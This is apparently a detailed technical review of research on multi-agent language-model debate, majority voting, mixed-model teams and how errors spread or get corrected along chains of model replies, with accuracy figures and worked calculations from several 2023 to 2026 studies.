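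When the two models differ, the equations predict that reading each other's replies can raise or lower their average belief in the right answer. Suppose A's belief in the right answer is 0.9 with a total weight of 18, and B's is 0.5 with a total weight of 2, where a larger weight makes a belief harder to move. After each has read both replies, A's expected belief is 0.88 and B's is 0.6, so their average rises from 0.70 to 0.74. If the weights are swapped, the average falls to 0.66. Under these assumptions, a contradiction helps if the model that is more often right is also harder to move. Post-training tends to make models firmer without making them much more accurate, so firmness may be a poor guide to which model is right.

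In the experiments, five copies of a small model either voted on their first answers or debated. For Qwen2.5-7B, the vote averaged 76.9% over seven test sets, and the best version of debate averaged 73.8%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 72.4% and 69.9%. The average accuracy of the individual copies stayed nearly flat on most tests, as the theorem predicts. On formal logic, though, Qwen's average fell from 49% to 40% over five rounds. That set has only 126 questions, but the drop suggests that debate can also make the copies less accurate.

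Choi and colleagues then used the answer key to lock every right answer as soon as a copy gave it, which sets c to zero. On formal logic, this raised Qwen's result after five rounds from 50% to 68%, but the method requires knowing the answers in advance. Two practical substitutes, which steered copies towards the previous round's majority answer, averaged 76% after two rounds, better than ordinary debate but slightly below the plain vote.

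These results contrast with those of *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023), which made this kind of debate popular. The study had three copies of ChatGPT debate for two rounds. On arithmetic, the debate was right 81.8% of the time and a majority vote 69.0%. On GSM8K, the figures were 85.0% and 81.0%, a gap no larger than the margins of error. In some debates, all the copies started with wrong answers and ended with the right one. The theorem allows for such cases, since a copy that gives a wrong answer can still assign some probability to the right one. But it implies that losses in other debates will offset these gains.

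Part of the disagreement may come from how software extracts the final answer from a free-form reply. When Choi and colleagues used the earlier study's extraction method on Qwen2.5-7B's GSM8K answers, debate scored 75.3% and the vote 67.0%. When they required a fixed answer format, the vote scored 94.0% and debate 88.7%. Debate may therefore have helped the copies write answers that the software could read, as well as find better ones. This check covers one test set and a different model, so it weakens the 2023 result but doesn't refute it.

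Later theoretical papers avoid the martingale theorem's conclusion by changing its assumptions. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds a private critique to the vote count and proves that belief in the right answer rises if the critique favours that answer. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) weights each reply by its stated confidence, which helps if more confident replies are more often correct. According to *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), the theorem doesn't apply to creative writing, which has no fixed list of answers.

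*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) draws on another model of debate, in which a reply that strongly fits the truth makes the next round more accurate than it would be without one. The next round could still be less accurate than the first answers. In all this work, the improvement depends on something in the exchange that favours the truth, and experiments would have to show whether real conversations contain it.

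### A lying scout and a private fact

Debaters in these experiments all see the same question. Models that work together often have different information, so they must also decide which model to believe. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes two tests of this situation with Claude models.

In one experiment, a listener made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, in a world it could not observe. Four scripted scouts each reported part of the truth, and one of them lied at a fixed rate. The listener had no warning that a source might be unreliable. But the reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report, and the listener could follow a simple policy of dropping a scout once two others had contradicted it. With higher rates of lying, accuracy in the route task stayed near 85% for Mythos 5 but fell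 to 62% for the Sonnet models.

In the other test, groups of four discussed and then voted on a choice between two options, such as whom to hire or which property to buy. The facts that all four members knew favoured the wrong option, and the facts that would have settled the choice in favour of the right one were each known to only one member. Over 400 trials per model, about 85% of the Mythos 5 groups gave the right option a majority. For the other Claude models, the share was between 17% and 36%, below the 50% expected from picking one option at random for each group. A single model with all the facts was right nearly every time. Anthropic notes that human groups fail in a similar way, because people don't mention facts that only they know, or don't press them once a consensus has formed.

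A listener that believes the lying scout trusts a lone source too much, while a group that ignores a member's private fact trusts one too little. Suppose a model receives 100 false reports and 100 true ones, each from a lone source that contradicts the others, and rejects 40% of both kinds. It makes 100 mistakes by accepting 60 false reports and rejecting 40 true ones. If an instruction to be sceptical raises the rejection rate to 70% for both, the model accepts only 30 false reports but rejects 70 true ones, so it still makes 100 mistakes.

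To make fewer mistakes of both kinds, the model has to reject false reports more often than true ones. For that it needs evidence to tell them apart, such as how often a source has been wrong or a fact it can check itself. Mythos 5 did best on both tests, which suggests that it was better at telling true reports from false ones, not just more or less sceptical than the other models.

Anthropic did not vary scepticism directly, but Hao and colleagues ran an experiment that comes close. They used first-round information to pick the 20% of GPT-4o copies most likely to adopt another copy's answer, and gave them a prompt that encouraged independence. Among these copies, harmful adoption fell by 1.4 percentage points and beneficial adoption by 2.1, with no detectable change in accuracy. When the researchers instead used the answer key to pick copies that were right but likely to give way, a similar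 prompt raised accuracy by 14.6 points. Stubbornness helps models that are right, but identifying those models requires a way to check the answers.

### When a contradiction leads to a correction

A mistaken model can adopt the right answer from another model only if one of the replies it sees contains that answer. On the disputed MMLU-Pro questions, 1,811 mistaken GPT-4o copies kept their answers when they reconsidered alone. About half of them had no correct copy to learn from, and only 11% faced a correct majority.

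When a correct answer was available, mistaken copies were more likely to give way than correct ones. Hao and colleagues adjusted for how many others shared each copy's answer and found that, after seeing only positions, mistaken copies adopted a correct answer 33% of the time, while correct copies adopted a wrong one 24% of the time. With full reasoning, the rates were 40% and 32%. If the rates for positions are used as rough values for w and c, accuracy would rise only where fewer than about 58% of the answers were right at the start. The pattern is less certain for other models, where the differences were within the margin of error.

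The number of copies that held an answer mattered more than whether it was correct. In a controlled version, the researchers showed 250 mistaken copies the positions of four others and varied how many of those were right. The share of mistaken copies that reached the right answer was 5.6% when none of the four had it, 14% when one did, 61% when two did and 89% when three did. Correct copies were just as easily swayed. When no other copy shared their answer, they adopted a wrong one 68% of the time after seeing the others' positions and 96% of the time after reading their reasoning. When three others agreed with them, they switched to a wrong answer about 6% of the time in both conditions.

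Reasons therefore don't automatically favour the truth. In another experiment, one peer gave a wrong answer in four different ways, and Hao and colleagues measured how often a model that had been assigned the right answer switched to the wrong one:

| How the peer presented the wrong answer | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| With a claim that it is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
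| With general text that doesn't solve the question | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| With plausible reasons specific to the question | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

Plausible reasons worked best on all three models. Empty text swayed GPT-4o but seemed to make DeepSeek-V4-Flash less likely to give way. The researchers chose the 500 cases from questions on which GPT-4o had shown signs of accepting wrong reasoning, so the rates are much higher than in ordinary debate, and GPT-4o's can't be fairly compared with the others'. The more elaborate messages were also longer, which may explain part of their effect.

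A correct argument is more likely to persuade another model when that model can check it. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) gave small teams of models puzzles about characters who always tell the truth, always lie or may do either. The models debated one character at a time, and each step had a known solution. Sound reasoning was the strongest predictor of improvement, although majority pressure still suppressed independent corrections.

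Wynn and colleagues' results also fit this pattern. Their groups did best on GSM8K, where a reader can redo the arithmetic, and worst on CommonSenseQA, where one question asks whether a product that doesn't last has a reputation for "wearing out" or "falling apart". But three test sets are too few to establish the pattern.

Asking another model to settle the dispute doesn't reliably correct the mistake. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) points out that a vote after a debate can override a minority that has the right answer. Shu describes an attempt to prevent this by having a model read the whole debate and letting it overturn the majority. Only 42.7% of its reversals were correct, and overall accuracy fell by 1.4 points.

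An unresolved contradiction can still be useful. Before Shu's seven judges saw each other's verdicts, their majority was right on 65% of the pieces of code that split them four to three, and on 86% of the rest. An outside check, such as running the code, was therefore most likely to find a mistake where the vote was close.

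## Does mixing models from different makers lead to better agreement?

In recent experiments, teams of differently trained models have usually done worse than teams of copies of their strongest member. If a split vote is a useful warning, a mixed team should produce more such warnings than a team of copies, but its models still have to resolve each contradiction correctly. Where mixing has helped, most of the gain has usually come from counting the models' separate votes, and discussion has added little.

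### What mixing can add and what it can cost

Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, put the case for mixing in mathematical form. They count a team's "effective channels", K, which are the independent lines of reasoning in its replies. Two replies that reason in nearly the same way count as one channel. Each new channel has a probability α of supplying evidence that the earlier ones missed. Under the paper's assumptions, the share of the original uncertainty about the answer that remains after K channels is on average at most

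(1 − α)^K.

If each channel of evidence removes at least 30% of the remaining uncertainty (α = 0.3), one channel leaves up to 70% of the original uncertainty and three leave up to 34%. Sixteen copies of a model that always reason alike form only one channel, so three different models could provide more evidence with far fewer replies.

The formula describes what an ideal reader could learn from all the replies together, but a majority vote can lose much of that information. Suppose one model is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions, two others are right on 60%, and their errors are independent. The majority is right on only 79%, because the two weaker models can outvote the stronger one. A majority vote among three models that are each right on 80%, again with independent errors, would be right on 90%. Mixing models can therefore lower accuracy before they read each other's replies.

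Discussion can add to the loss if the weaker model sounds more certain. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, had three small open models rate their confidence in their first answers from 0 to 100. Qwen2.5-7B's ratings averaged 97.6 when it was wrong, while Llama-3.1-8B's averaged 90.5 when it was right. A reader that relied on these ratings would tend to side with Qwen regardless of which model was right. In the debates that followed, the software listed the most confident replies first, so a model that habitually gave high ratings could have its replies read first.

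### Two mixed pairs with very different results

Bertalanič and Fortuna's teams had ten members each. In a debate, every member gave an answer, then answered again twice, each time after reading the other nine members' answers, confidence ratings and shortened reasoning. In a second condition, members reconsidered their own answers twice without seeing anyone else's. A vote decided the team's final answer in both conditions.

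The questions came from GSM-Hard, which puts large, unusual numbers into school mathematics problems, and from MMLU-Hard, a selection of difficult subjects such as college physics and professional accounting. The mixed teams had five copies of each of two models. The table shows the percentage of questions each team got right:

| Team | GSM-Hard, debate | GSM-Hard, no exchange | MMLU-Hard, debate | MMLU-Hard, no exchange |
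|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten Qwen | 58.8 | 61.0 | 60.7 | 66.7 |
| Ten Llama | 39.3 | 41.0 | 45.0 | 47.7 |
| Ten Ministral | 20.7 | 48.3 | 62.0 | 65.3 |
| Qwen and Llama | 33.7 | 35.0 | 48.3 | 51.7 |
| Llama and Ministral | 62.0 | 50.0 | 48.0 | 54.5 |

In six of eight comparisons, a team mixing two models did worse than the better of the two teams that used only one of those models. The models didn't communicate in four of the eight comparisons, and the mixed team still did worse in three of those four. Much of the loss may therefore come from replacing half of the stronger model's votes with a weaker model's.

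The mixed Qwen–Llama team was already doing badly on GSM-Hard before its members had read each other's answers. At least one of its ten first answers was right on only 19.3% of the questions, compared with 39.7% for ten copies of Qwen and 45.3% for ten copies of Llama. A single Qwen copy was right on 25.6%, so a team with five of them should have done at least as well. Chance is unlikely to explain so large a shortfall. The mixed team may have faced harder questions or run under different settings, in which case its score of 33.7% is not comparable with Qwen's 58.8%. It also scored about as low without any exchange, so Llama misleading the stronger Qwen can't explain most of the gap between those scores.

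At least one of the Llama–Ministral team's first answers was right on 54.0% of the GSM-Hard questions, close to the 57.0% for ten copies of Ministral. After debate, the mixed team's vote chose the right answer much more often. At the end of the all-Ministral debate, at least one copy had the right answer on 53.0% of the questions, but the vote chose it on only 20.7%. In the mixed team, at least one model had the right answer on 67.0%, and the vote chose it on 62.0%.

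One possible reason is that Llama made the mixed team less likely to abandon right answers. In the last round of the same-model debates, 70% of the Ministral copies that had been right switched to a wrong answer, compared with 10.9% of the Llama copies. It is unclear whether Ministral itself switched less often in the mixed team, because the paper doesn't report the two models' switches separately. The all-Ministral team also got only 31.3% right after reading solutions to unrelated problems, so persuasive wrong answers can't be the only cause of Ministral's trouble on GSM-Hard.

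The flip rates don't explain why one pair did so much better. In the last round on GSM-Hard, the Qwen–Llama team changed 1.6% of answers from correct to wrong and 6.4% from wrong to correct. For Llama–Ministral, the rates were 7.0% and 8.2%. On MMLU-Hard, they were 7.0% and 9.2% for Qwen–Llama, and 6.6% and 7.5% for Llama–Ministral. These appear to be shares of all answers, unlike Ministral's 70%, which is a share of the correct answers. Corrections outnumbered losses in all four cases, although the text of the paper states the opposite for MMLU-Hard. Qwen–Llama, the unsuccessful pair, had the larger net gain on GSM-Hard, so most of the difference between the pairs must have arisen before the last round.

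The evidence that debate did harm is clearer on MMLU-Hard. In the Qwen–Llama team, the share of questions that at least one member answered correctly fell from 74.7% to 65.0% during debate but rose to 81.3% when the members reconsidered alone. The Llama–Ministral team's share fell from 73.5% to 65.5% during debate and rose to 85.0% when the members reconsidered alone. Members seem to have given up right answers that few others shared. In both teams, more than 80% of the final answers matched the most common answer among the other members.

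These results cover only two mixed teams and 100 questions per task. The paper describes a single run, but one run of 100 questions can't produce a score of 33.7%, so some figures may be averages of several runs. The Llama–Ministral team's 12-point gain from debate on GSM-Hard is large, but it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

### Separating variety from strength

An experiment testing whether differences between models help has to account for how good each model is. Suppose one model is right on 90% of questions, another on 70%, and their mixed team on 82%. The team scores 2 points above its members' average but 8 points below the better model. Someone who could identify the better model in advance would get more questions right by using it alone. The main chart in Yang, Qu and colleagues' paper compares a mixture of three models with the average of the three, so it can't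 show that mixing is better than choosing the best one.

Mixed teams usually do worse than the best same-model team. In *M3MAD-Bench* (2026), a broad test of debate methods, most mixed teams scored between the worst and the best same-model teams, though a few beat the best.

Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) ran a much larger comparison in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*. They sorted small and medium-sized open models into strong, middle and weak groups by how well each did alone, then built 230 mixed teams, including 80 teams of three that covered every combination of strengths. The tasks were arithmetic, GSM8K, MMLU and CommonSenseQA, with 100 questions each.

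Accuracy closely followed the strength of the models. Three different strong models averaged 93.7% after debate, three middle ones 87.0% and three weak ones 75.6%. All of these teams were mixed, so mixing can't explain the 18-point range. The paper also reports no benefit from including more model families once it controls for model strength.

Their design also separates the benefit of using different models from the benefit of letting them debate. Three models that debate for three rounds write nine replies, so as a control, the researchers drew three separate answers from each of the same models and took a majority vote over all nine. The vote was right on 89.4% of questions and the debate on 88.4%. This difference was small but statistically significant, and it reappeared with a second set of questions (1.04 points on the first set, 0.93 on the second). Debate did better than the vote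 in only 83 of 320 comparisons, though many of the others were ties.

In teams of three made from two models, with the stronger one used twice, debate scored 2.7 points below a vote by the same team. In teams of five with four different models, debate matched the vote. It beat the vote significantly in only one case, by 2.8 points on MMLU, when the weakest model was used twice. More variety may therefore reduce the harm from discussion, although the more varied teams were also larger.

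Mixed teams overturned 63.7% of the wrong majorities in their first answers, compared with 42.9% for same-model teams. Some of this difference may again come from model strength, because a mixed team can contain one strong model with the right answer and two weaker ones without it. Nearly all the benefit of debate came from the first exchange. In ten mixed teams that the researchers followed for longer, accuracy rose from 84.6% to 87.2% after one exchange and then stayed flat.

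The measured benefit of debate depends on what it is compared with. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, audited nine published studies of systems in which models exchange messages. In 123 comparisons, the system beat a single answer from one model, but in 53 of these, the advantage disappeared against a vote over several separate answers. The audit isn't limited to mixed teams, but comparing a mixed debate with a single answer has the same flaw, because it counts gains that extra attempts would have achieved as benefits of the exchange.

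Technical limits can distort the results in the other direction. Some of Ferreira and colleagues' reasoning models wrote so much that the transcript filled the context, leaving no room for a final answer. In same-model teams, this made debate look 1.8 points worse than voting, and the gap almost vanished when the researchers allowed longer transcripts. Bertalanič and Fortuna had a similar problem with Ministral on MMLU-Hard. With a limit of 350 tokens per reply, most of its final replies in debate contained no readable answer, and it scored 26.3 points lower than without exchange. Raising the limit to 1,024 tokens cut the gap to 3.3 points. The same could happen in a mixed team that includes a model that writes long replies, so researchers should check for missing answers before they attribute a poor result to mixing models.

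### Do models from different families disagree more?

Current models seem to disagree more across families but rarely change their positions. Qian (2026) tested this in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* with 50 survey questions about political and social opinions, which have no right answer. One group had three copies of GPT-5.6 Terra, another had Luna, Terra and Sol from the GPT-5.6 family, and a third had Terra, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B and Thinking Machines' Inkling.

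Each model first chose an answer and explained it. The models then replied to one another in pairs or threes, with instructions that varied from turn to turn. Under friendly instructions, models were instructed to look for common ground, and under hostile ones, to stress-test the other's position. Neutral instructions added nothing. After each reply, the model rated how much it agreed with the message it had answered and stated its current position.

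Without a tone instruction, the models mostly agreed. In the two-member debates, they strongly agreed with the other's message in 87% of replies in the same-model group, 70% in the one-family group and 67% in the mixed-family group. Mixing families made a bigger difference under the hostile instruction, where the share of replies that leaned towards disagreement was 12% in the same-model group, 23% in the one-family group and 44% in the mixed-family group. Strong disagreement appeared in only nine of 7,797 replies.

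The disagreement appeared in the wording of the replies as well as in the ratings. Gemini 3.8 Flash rated a sample of the replies without seeing the models' own ratings, and matched them in 82 to 92% of cases. It matched them least often in the mixed-family groups, where it sometimes judged a reply to be more critical than the model's own rating suggested.

The models rarely changed their answers to the survey questions. In the two-member debates, they switched in 4.1% of turns in the same-model group, 5.2% in the one-family group and 4.8% in the mixed group. Over whole debates, including those with three members, they kept their original option in 92 to 97% of cases. When a model switched, it had usually just accepted an objection. Models that strongly agreed with a peer's criticism changed their option every time in the same-model and one-family groups and 55% of the time in the mixed group,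 though each group had only 16 to 20 such cases.

A debate can still change a model's reasons. In one exchange, Terra and Inkling both rejected the claim that a university education matters more for boys than for girls. Terra objected to two of Inkling's arguments, that university suits everyone and that it is a fundamental right. Inkling conceded both points and revised its explanation but did not change its answer.

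Qian then privately told one member of each mixed pair to oppose the other's message. The other member's replies leaned towards disagreement 76% of the time, up from 26%, but it changed its option in only 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% in the original debates. Telling models to argue more may therefore produce more disagreement in the conversation while barely changing the answers.

A stable answer to an opinion question isn't necessarily a failure, because there is no error to correct. The overall switching rates also include pairs that began with the same option and so had less reason to change. Still, the small models in Bertalanič and Fortuna's mixed teams switched far more often, changing 22 to 38% of their answers in the last round alone.

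Newer models may change their answers less often. When Bertalanič and Fortuna repeated their experiment with ten copies of Qwen3-8B in thinking mode, the copies changed only 2 to 6% of their answers per round. Debate raised accuracy on MMLU-Hard from 86% to 90%, compared with 87% when the copies reconsidered alone, but slightly lowered accuracy on GSM-Hard. They did not test a mixed team of reasoning models, so it is unclear whether differences in training would have helped.

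Mixed groups can also lose variety when there is no contradiction to settle. In *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate*, five small models from different families worked on creative tasks. On one set of tasks, debate scored higher than voting on quality (85.6 versus 79.2) but lower on variety between sessions (3.29 versus 3.41). On another set, debate also scored lower on variety (2.63 versus 2.89). A modified debate method restored the variety with similar quality, so the loss depends partly on how the models debate.

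### When mixing has helped

The most dependable gains have come from voting, especially among weaker models on questions of knowledge. In 19 cases, Ferreira and colleagues' weak and middle teams beat their best member's score by at least 10 points after debating. The average gain in those cases was 13.5 points from debate and 16.4 from a vote over the same models' separate answers. Taking a vote among several different models can therefore help considerably when no single model is clearly best.

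Yang, Qu and colleagues report that two diverse agents can match or exceed sixteen similar ones, but they also count agents as diverse if they have different prompts, tools or personas (assigned characters or styles of reasoning). In one of their tests, all teams used the same three models and only the personas differed. On GSM8K, debating teams of eight answered 85.7% of questions correctly with varied personas and 75.4% without that variety, so this gain can't come from mixing models. Ferreira and colleagues found instead that personas made small models less accurate, although varied personas did less harm than nearly identical ones.

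Some earlier studies were more favourable to mixed debate. Ferreira and colleagues, reviewing the literature, describe differences between models as the most consistently supported explanation for the gains from debate. But when they compared debate with votes from the same models, their results suggested that much of the gain could have come without discussion.

Training models to use each other's replies may help too. In *Learning from Self-Debate*, a team of three Qwen3-4B and two Qwen2.5-3B models, all from the same developer and all trained for debate, gained 5.0 points on average from debating and improved on all four test sets. The most accurate team, at 56.9%, consisted of two differently trained versions of Qwen3-4B, so the most helpful variety in that experiment came from later training rather than from a different base model.

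Different information offers another reason for models to talk. Let Y be the right answer, X the material that every member sees, X₁ to Xₙ the material that only one member sees, and H the full transcript of their discussion. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that

if I(Y; X₁, …, Xₙ | X) = 0, then I(Y; H | X) = 0,

where I measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In words, if the private material adds nothing about the answer, the discussion can't add anything either.

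The theorem assumes an ideal reader who already draws every possible conclusion from the shared material. Real models don't, and a model that never learned when the bridge opened can learn it from one that did. If X₁ to Xₙ also include what each model learned in training, the condition no longer holds for models with different knowledge, so the theorem doesn't rule out a benefit from mixing. The theorem does explain why having a similar model read the same question often adds little.

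Private facts may be useful only in combination. Suppose three members each know one number, either 0 or 1, chosen at random, and the question is whether the sum is odd. The group can work out the answer if everyone shares their number, but if one member stays silent, the other two can do no better than guess.

Qian recommends giving members different information, environments or tools instead of relying on differences between models, but did not test this. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tried splitting the evidence among debaters that all used the same open model. The debaters did worse than random guessing among the four options. Similarly, most of the Claude groups in Anthropic's test failed to bring out the facts that only one member knew.

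## Do errors grow or shrink along a chain of replies?

Errors tend to shrink when each model revises earlier answers to the same question, and to spread when each model uses the previous reply in a new task. This difference explains much of the disagreement between two 2026 studies. Jamshidi and colleagues found that an error score fell by about a third over three replies, while *The Hallucination Snowball* found that errors became harder to detect over four stages. Both studies used short chains, and only Jamshidi and colleagues combined models from different developers.

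### How errors would add up without corrections

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) gives a formula for a chain of d models that each fail with probability V₁:

V_d = 1 − (1 − V₁)^d.

If each model fails 5% of the time, a chain of three fails 14% of the time and a chain of ten fails 40% of the time. These figures assume that the models fail independently and that the result is right only if every model was right. If later models sometimes repair earlier mistakes, the figures are only upper limits.

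The effect of shared errors depends on whether the second model revises the first one's answer or only builds on it. Take the earlier pairs of models that each err 20% of the time, one pair with independent errors and one with a correlation of 0.5. If a chain succeeds only when both models do, the independent pair fails in 36% of chains and the correlated pair in 28%, because more of the correlated pair's errors fall on the same tasks. Suppose instead that the second model corrects every error it would not have made itself and never spoils a right answer. Only the joint failures remain, which are the 4% and 12% calculated earlier. Under these idealised assumptions, different training helps in a chain that revises answers but can do harm in one that only passes work on.

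### Three models revise one answer

Jamshidi and colleagues had GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct write about ten subjects, including photosynthesis, vaccines and the Roman Empire. They ran 250 chains of two replies and 250 chains of three. Each model saw the prompt and all earlier replies.

Their software splits each reply into claims and compares each claim with a list of verified reference facts. It does this with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The rule-based score of a claim is

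r = ((1 − s) + λψ) / (1 + λ),

where s is the claim's similarity to the closest reference fact, ψ measures its resemblance to known patterns of error, such as invented names or impossible dates, and λ sets the weight of ψ. A language model also estimates how likely each claim is to be false. The reply's error score is a weighted average of the two methods, and the rule-based part counts for more when the reference facts match the reply's claims closely and evenly.

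The amplification factor is the last reply's error score divided by the first reply's. In the chains of two, the score fell from 0.413 to 0.345, a factor of 0.84. In the chains of three, it fell from 0.422 to 0.272, a factor of 0.645.

A score of 0.272 doesn't mean that 27% of the claims were wrong. The formula for ψ gives 0.5 to a claim that resembles no error pattern. If λ is 1, even a claim that matches a reference fact perfectly gets a rule-based score of 0.25. Such a minimum also distorts the amplification factor. If 0.2 points of every reply's score were unavoidable, the rest of the score would have fallen by two thirds over the three replies, while the total fell by one third.

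The score may also penalise true claims that are missing from the reference list. The score varied more between subjects, from 0.265 for photosynthesis to 0.487 for black holes, than between first and third replies. The researchers suggest that abstract or broad subjects are harder for the models, but gaps in the reference list would produce the same pattern. A model that replaced an unusual detail with a textbook statement could then lower the score even if the detail was true.

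Factual accuracy, which measures how well a reply's claims agree with the reference facts, also fell, from 0.789 to 0.769 in the chains of three. Errors and accuracy can fall together when a model drops correct claims and makes wrong ones vaguer. Suppose a reply contains seven correct claims that score 0.2 each for error and three wrong ones that score 0.9 each. Its average error score is 0.41, and 70% of its claims are correct. If the next model drops one correct claim and rewrites the wrong ones so vaguely that they score only 0.4 each, the error score falls to 0.27, but only 67% of the remaining claims are correct.

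Whether the chain did better than a model that could consult retrieved documents also depends on the measure. The model with retrieval had a higher error score than the chain (0.352 against 0.272) but also higher accuracy (0.815 against 0.769). Elsewhere the paper gives 0.333 and 0.798 for what appears to be the same baseline, so small differences in these comparisons deserve little weight.

### What became of the individual claims

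Jamshidi and colleagues also matched each claim to the most similar claim in the next reply. On average over the two steps, later models corrected 35.2% of the claims in this analysis, weakened 19.4%, preserved 21.3% as errors and amplified 7.3%. They deleted 11.4%, meaning the next reply contained nothing similar, and changed the meaning of 1.6%. The remaining 3.8% were correct claims that a later model distorted or needlessly removed. The models corrected more claims at the second step than at the first (38.6% against 31.8%) and amplified fewer (5.6% against 8.9%).

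These categories all start from an existing claim, so they leave out new errors that later models add. In the bridge example, B's 53 years and C's story about the iron have no counterpart in A's history. The analysis would record what happened to the date 1878 but miss both errors it caused. The error score of a whole reply includes new claims, but because it is an average, it can't show which of them came from an earlier mistake.

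### A ranking of models that is a ranking of positions

The paper ranks LLaMA as the most reliable of the three models and GPT-5.3 as the least. However, GPT-5.3's overall score of 0.417564 exactly equals the average of the two first-reply scores, 0.412643 and 0.422485, and LLaMA's overall score of 0.272413 equals the third-reply score. The paper's averages are also consistent with DeepSeek-V3 always replying second. So in the 500 main chains, GPT-5.3 seems to have always replied first, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA third.

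The effect of the model therefore can't be separated from the effect of its position. GPT-5.3 may have scored worst because it had no earlier reply to revise. Or the score may have fallen because a model that would have scored well anyway wrote last. The paper's single-model baseline doesn't settle this, because its error score and accuracy match those of GPT-5.3's first replies. The paper reports no score for LLaMA writing alone.

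The same problem affects any prediction about longer chains. The paper proposes that the error score h follows

hᵢ = αhᵢ₋₁ + δ,

where α is the share of the previous score that carries over and δ is a constant contribution from the prompt. If α is between −1 and 1, the score settles at a fixed value. Under this equation, each change is α times the previous change. The published averages imply that the score fell by 0.071 at the second reply and by 0.079 at the third, so α would be about 1.12. The falls would then keep growing, and the score would become negative by the sixth reply, which is impossible. The larger fall at the third reply may simply reflect the switch to LLaMA.

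The paper lists longer chains of five and seven models among its set-ups, which would help answer this question, but it reports no results for them. It also reports none for its chains with seeded errors, which are known falsehoods that experimenters place in an early reply.

### Does the order of the models matter?

In a separate comparison, Jamshidi and colleagues tried all six orders of the three models:

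| Order | Final error score | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3, LLaMA | 0.263 | 0.772 |
| DeepSeek-V3, GPT-5.3, LLaMA | 0.271 | 0.769 |
| GPT-5.3, LLaMA, DeepSeek-V3 | 0.286 | 0.776 |
| LLaMA, GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 | 0.304 | 0.781 |
| LLaMA, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-5.3 | 0.326 | 0.789 |
| DeepSeek-V3, LLaMA, GPT-5.3 | 0.338 | 0.791 |

The last model in the chain affects the final score most. Swapping the first two changes it by at most 0.018, whereas the best order ending with LLaMA and the worst one ending with GPT-5.3 differ by 0.075. The order at the top of the table scored 0.272 in the main experiment and 0.263 here, so differences of about 0.01 may be noise. The paper doesn't report how many chains it ran for each order.

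These results are better evidence of correction than the main experiment. GPT-5.3 averaged 0.418 when it wrote first and 0.332 when it wrote last, and a change of model can't explain that difference. Revision alone probably accounts for some of the improvement, since a single model scored 0.371 when it revised its own reply. It is unclear whether that model was GPT-5.3, so the comparison gives only a rough idea of how much the other models contributed.

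The best order also depends on the goal. Chains that ended with GPT-5.3 had the highest error scores but also the highest factual accuracy. The paper doesn't give the first reply's score for each order, so errors may have grown in some of these chains. If LLaMA scored 0.30 when it wrote first, a chain that started with LLaMA and ended at 0.326 would have an amplification factor of 1.09.

### A wrong figure in a company report

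The pipeline in *The Hallucination Snowball* has four agents. A researcher extracts figures from company filings, an analyst calculates changes and ratios, a writer turns these into a narrative of 300 to 500 words, and a reviewer checks whether the text is consistent. Each agent sees only the previous agent's output. In the main experiment, all four were copies of GPT-4o-mini, so the study can't show whether differences in training help.

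The experiment covered 140 questions from FinanceBench, a test set based on real filings. After the researcher replied, software changed two or three figures per question, 346 in all. It raised or lowered amounts by 15 to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points.

The paper describes four states that such an error passes through. In its example, Boeing's cost of goods sold is $63.1 billion, but the researcher's text gives $71.2 billion. The error starts as a raw fact that anyone with the filing can check. It becomes a derived claim when the analyst calculates that costs rose by 8.3%. The writer then makes it part of a narrative about rising costs and supply chain disruptions. In the final state, which the paper calls invisible, the reviewer approves the reasoning without seeing any source.

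Without the filings, GPT-4o detected 72.0% of the seeded errors in the researcher's text, 60.4% in the analyst's, 53.2% in the writer's and 50.9% in the reviewer's. The detection rate of a program that compared figures with the source material fell from 91.9% to 67.1%. The rates dropped most when the analyst and the writer changed the form of the information, and the reviewer's pass made little difference.

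Neither method detected 82 of the errors (23.7%) in the final text. The paper counts these errors as having survived, but some may have gone undetected because the writer left them out. In a second version of the pipeline, which used Gemini 2.5 Flash and had no checks, the share of seeded errors still present in the text fell from 96.8% at the first stage to 92.2%, 65.9% and finally 60.7%.

Dividing the last share by the first gives 0.63, close to the amplification factor of 0.645 in Jamshidi and colleagues' chains. The two numbers measure different things, so the match is probably a coincidence. But a ratio below 1 means that the wrong figures themselves also became fewer in the pipeline that seems to show errors growing. The count doesn't include false growth rates or explanations based on those figures, and these are the main concern of *The Hallucination Snowball*.

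More capable models detected more of the errors at the first stage, where they were easiest to find. Llama-3-70B detected 51.4% and Qwen3.5-397B detected 87.0%. Even Qwen missed about one in seven of the altered dollar amounts, since a cost that is off by 15% can still look plausible for a large company. The paper projects that Qwen would detect only 60 to 65% at the last stage, but didn't test this.

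### Why the escape rates don't predict survival

*The Hallucination Snowball* models the four states as a Markov process, in which an error's next step depends only on its current state. It gives three "escape probabilities", 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3%. These come from a version of the Gemini pipeline in which a program checked the figures after each of the first three agents, and each percentage is the share of seeded errors that one check missed. The paper multiplies them to predict how many errors would survive:

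0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 ≈ 10.6%.

In fact, 16.2% survived. The paper attributes the gap to errors that the program missed because an agent had rounded a figure or changed its units. That can't be the whole explanation, because the escape rates already include those errors.

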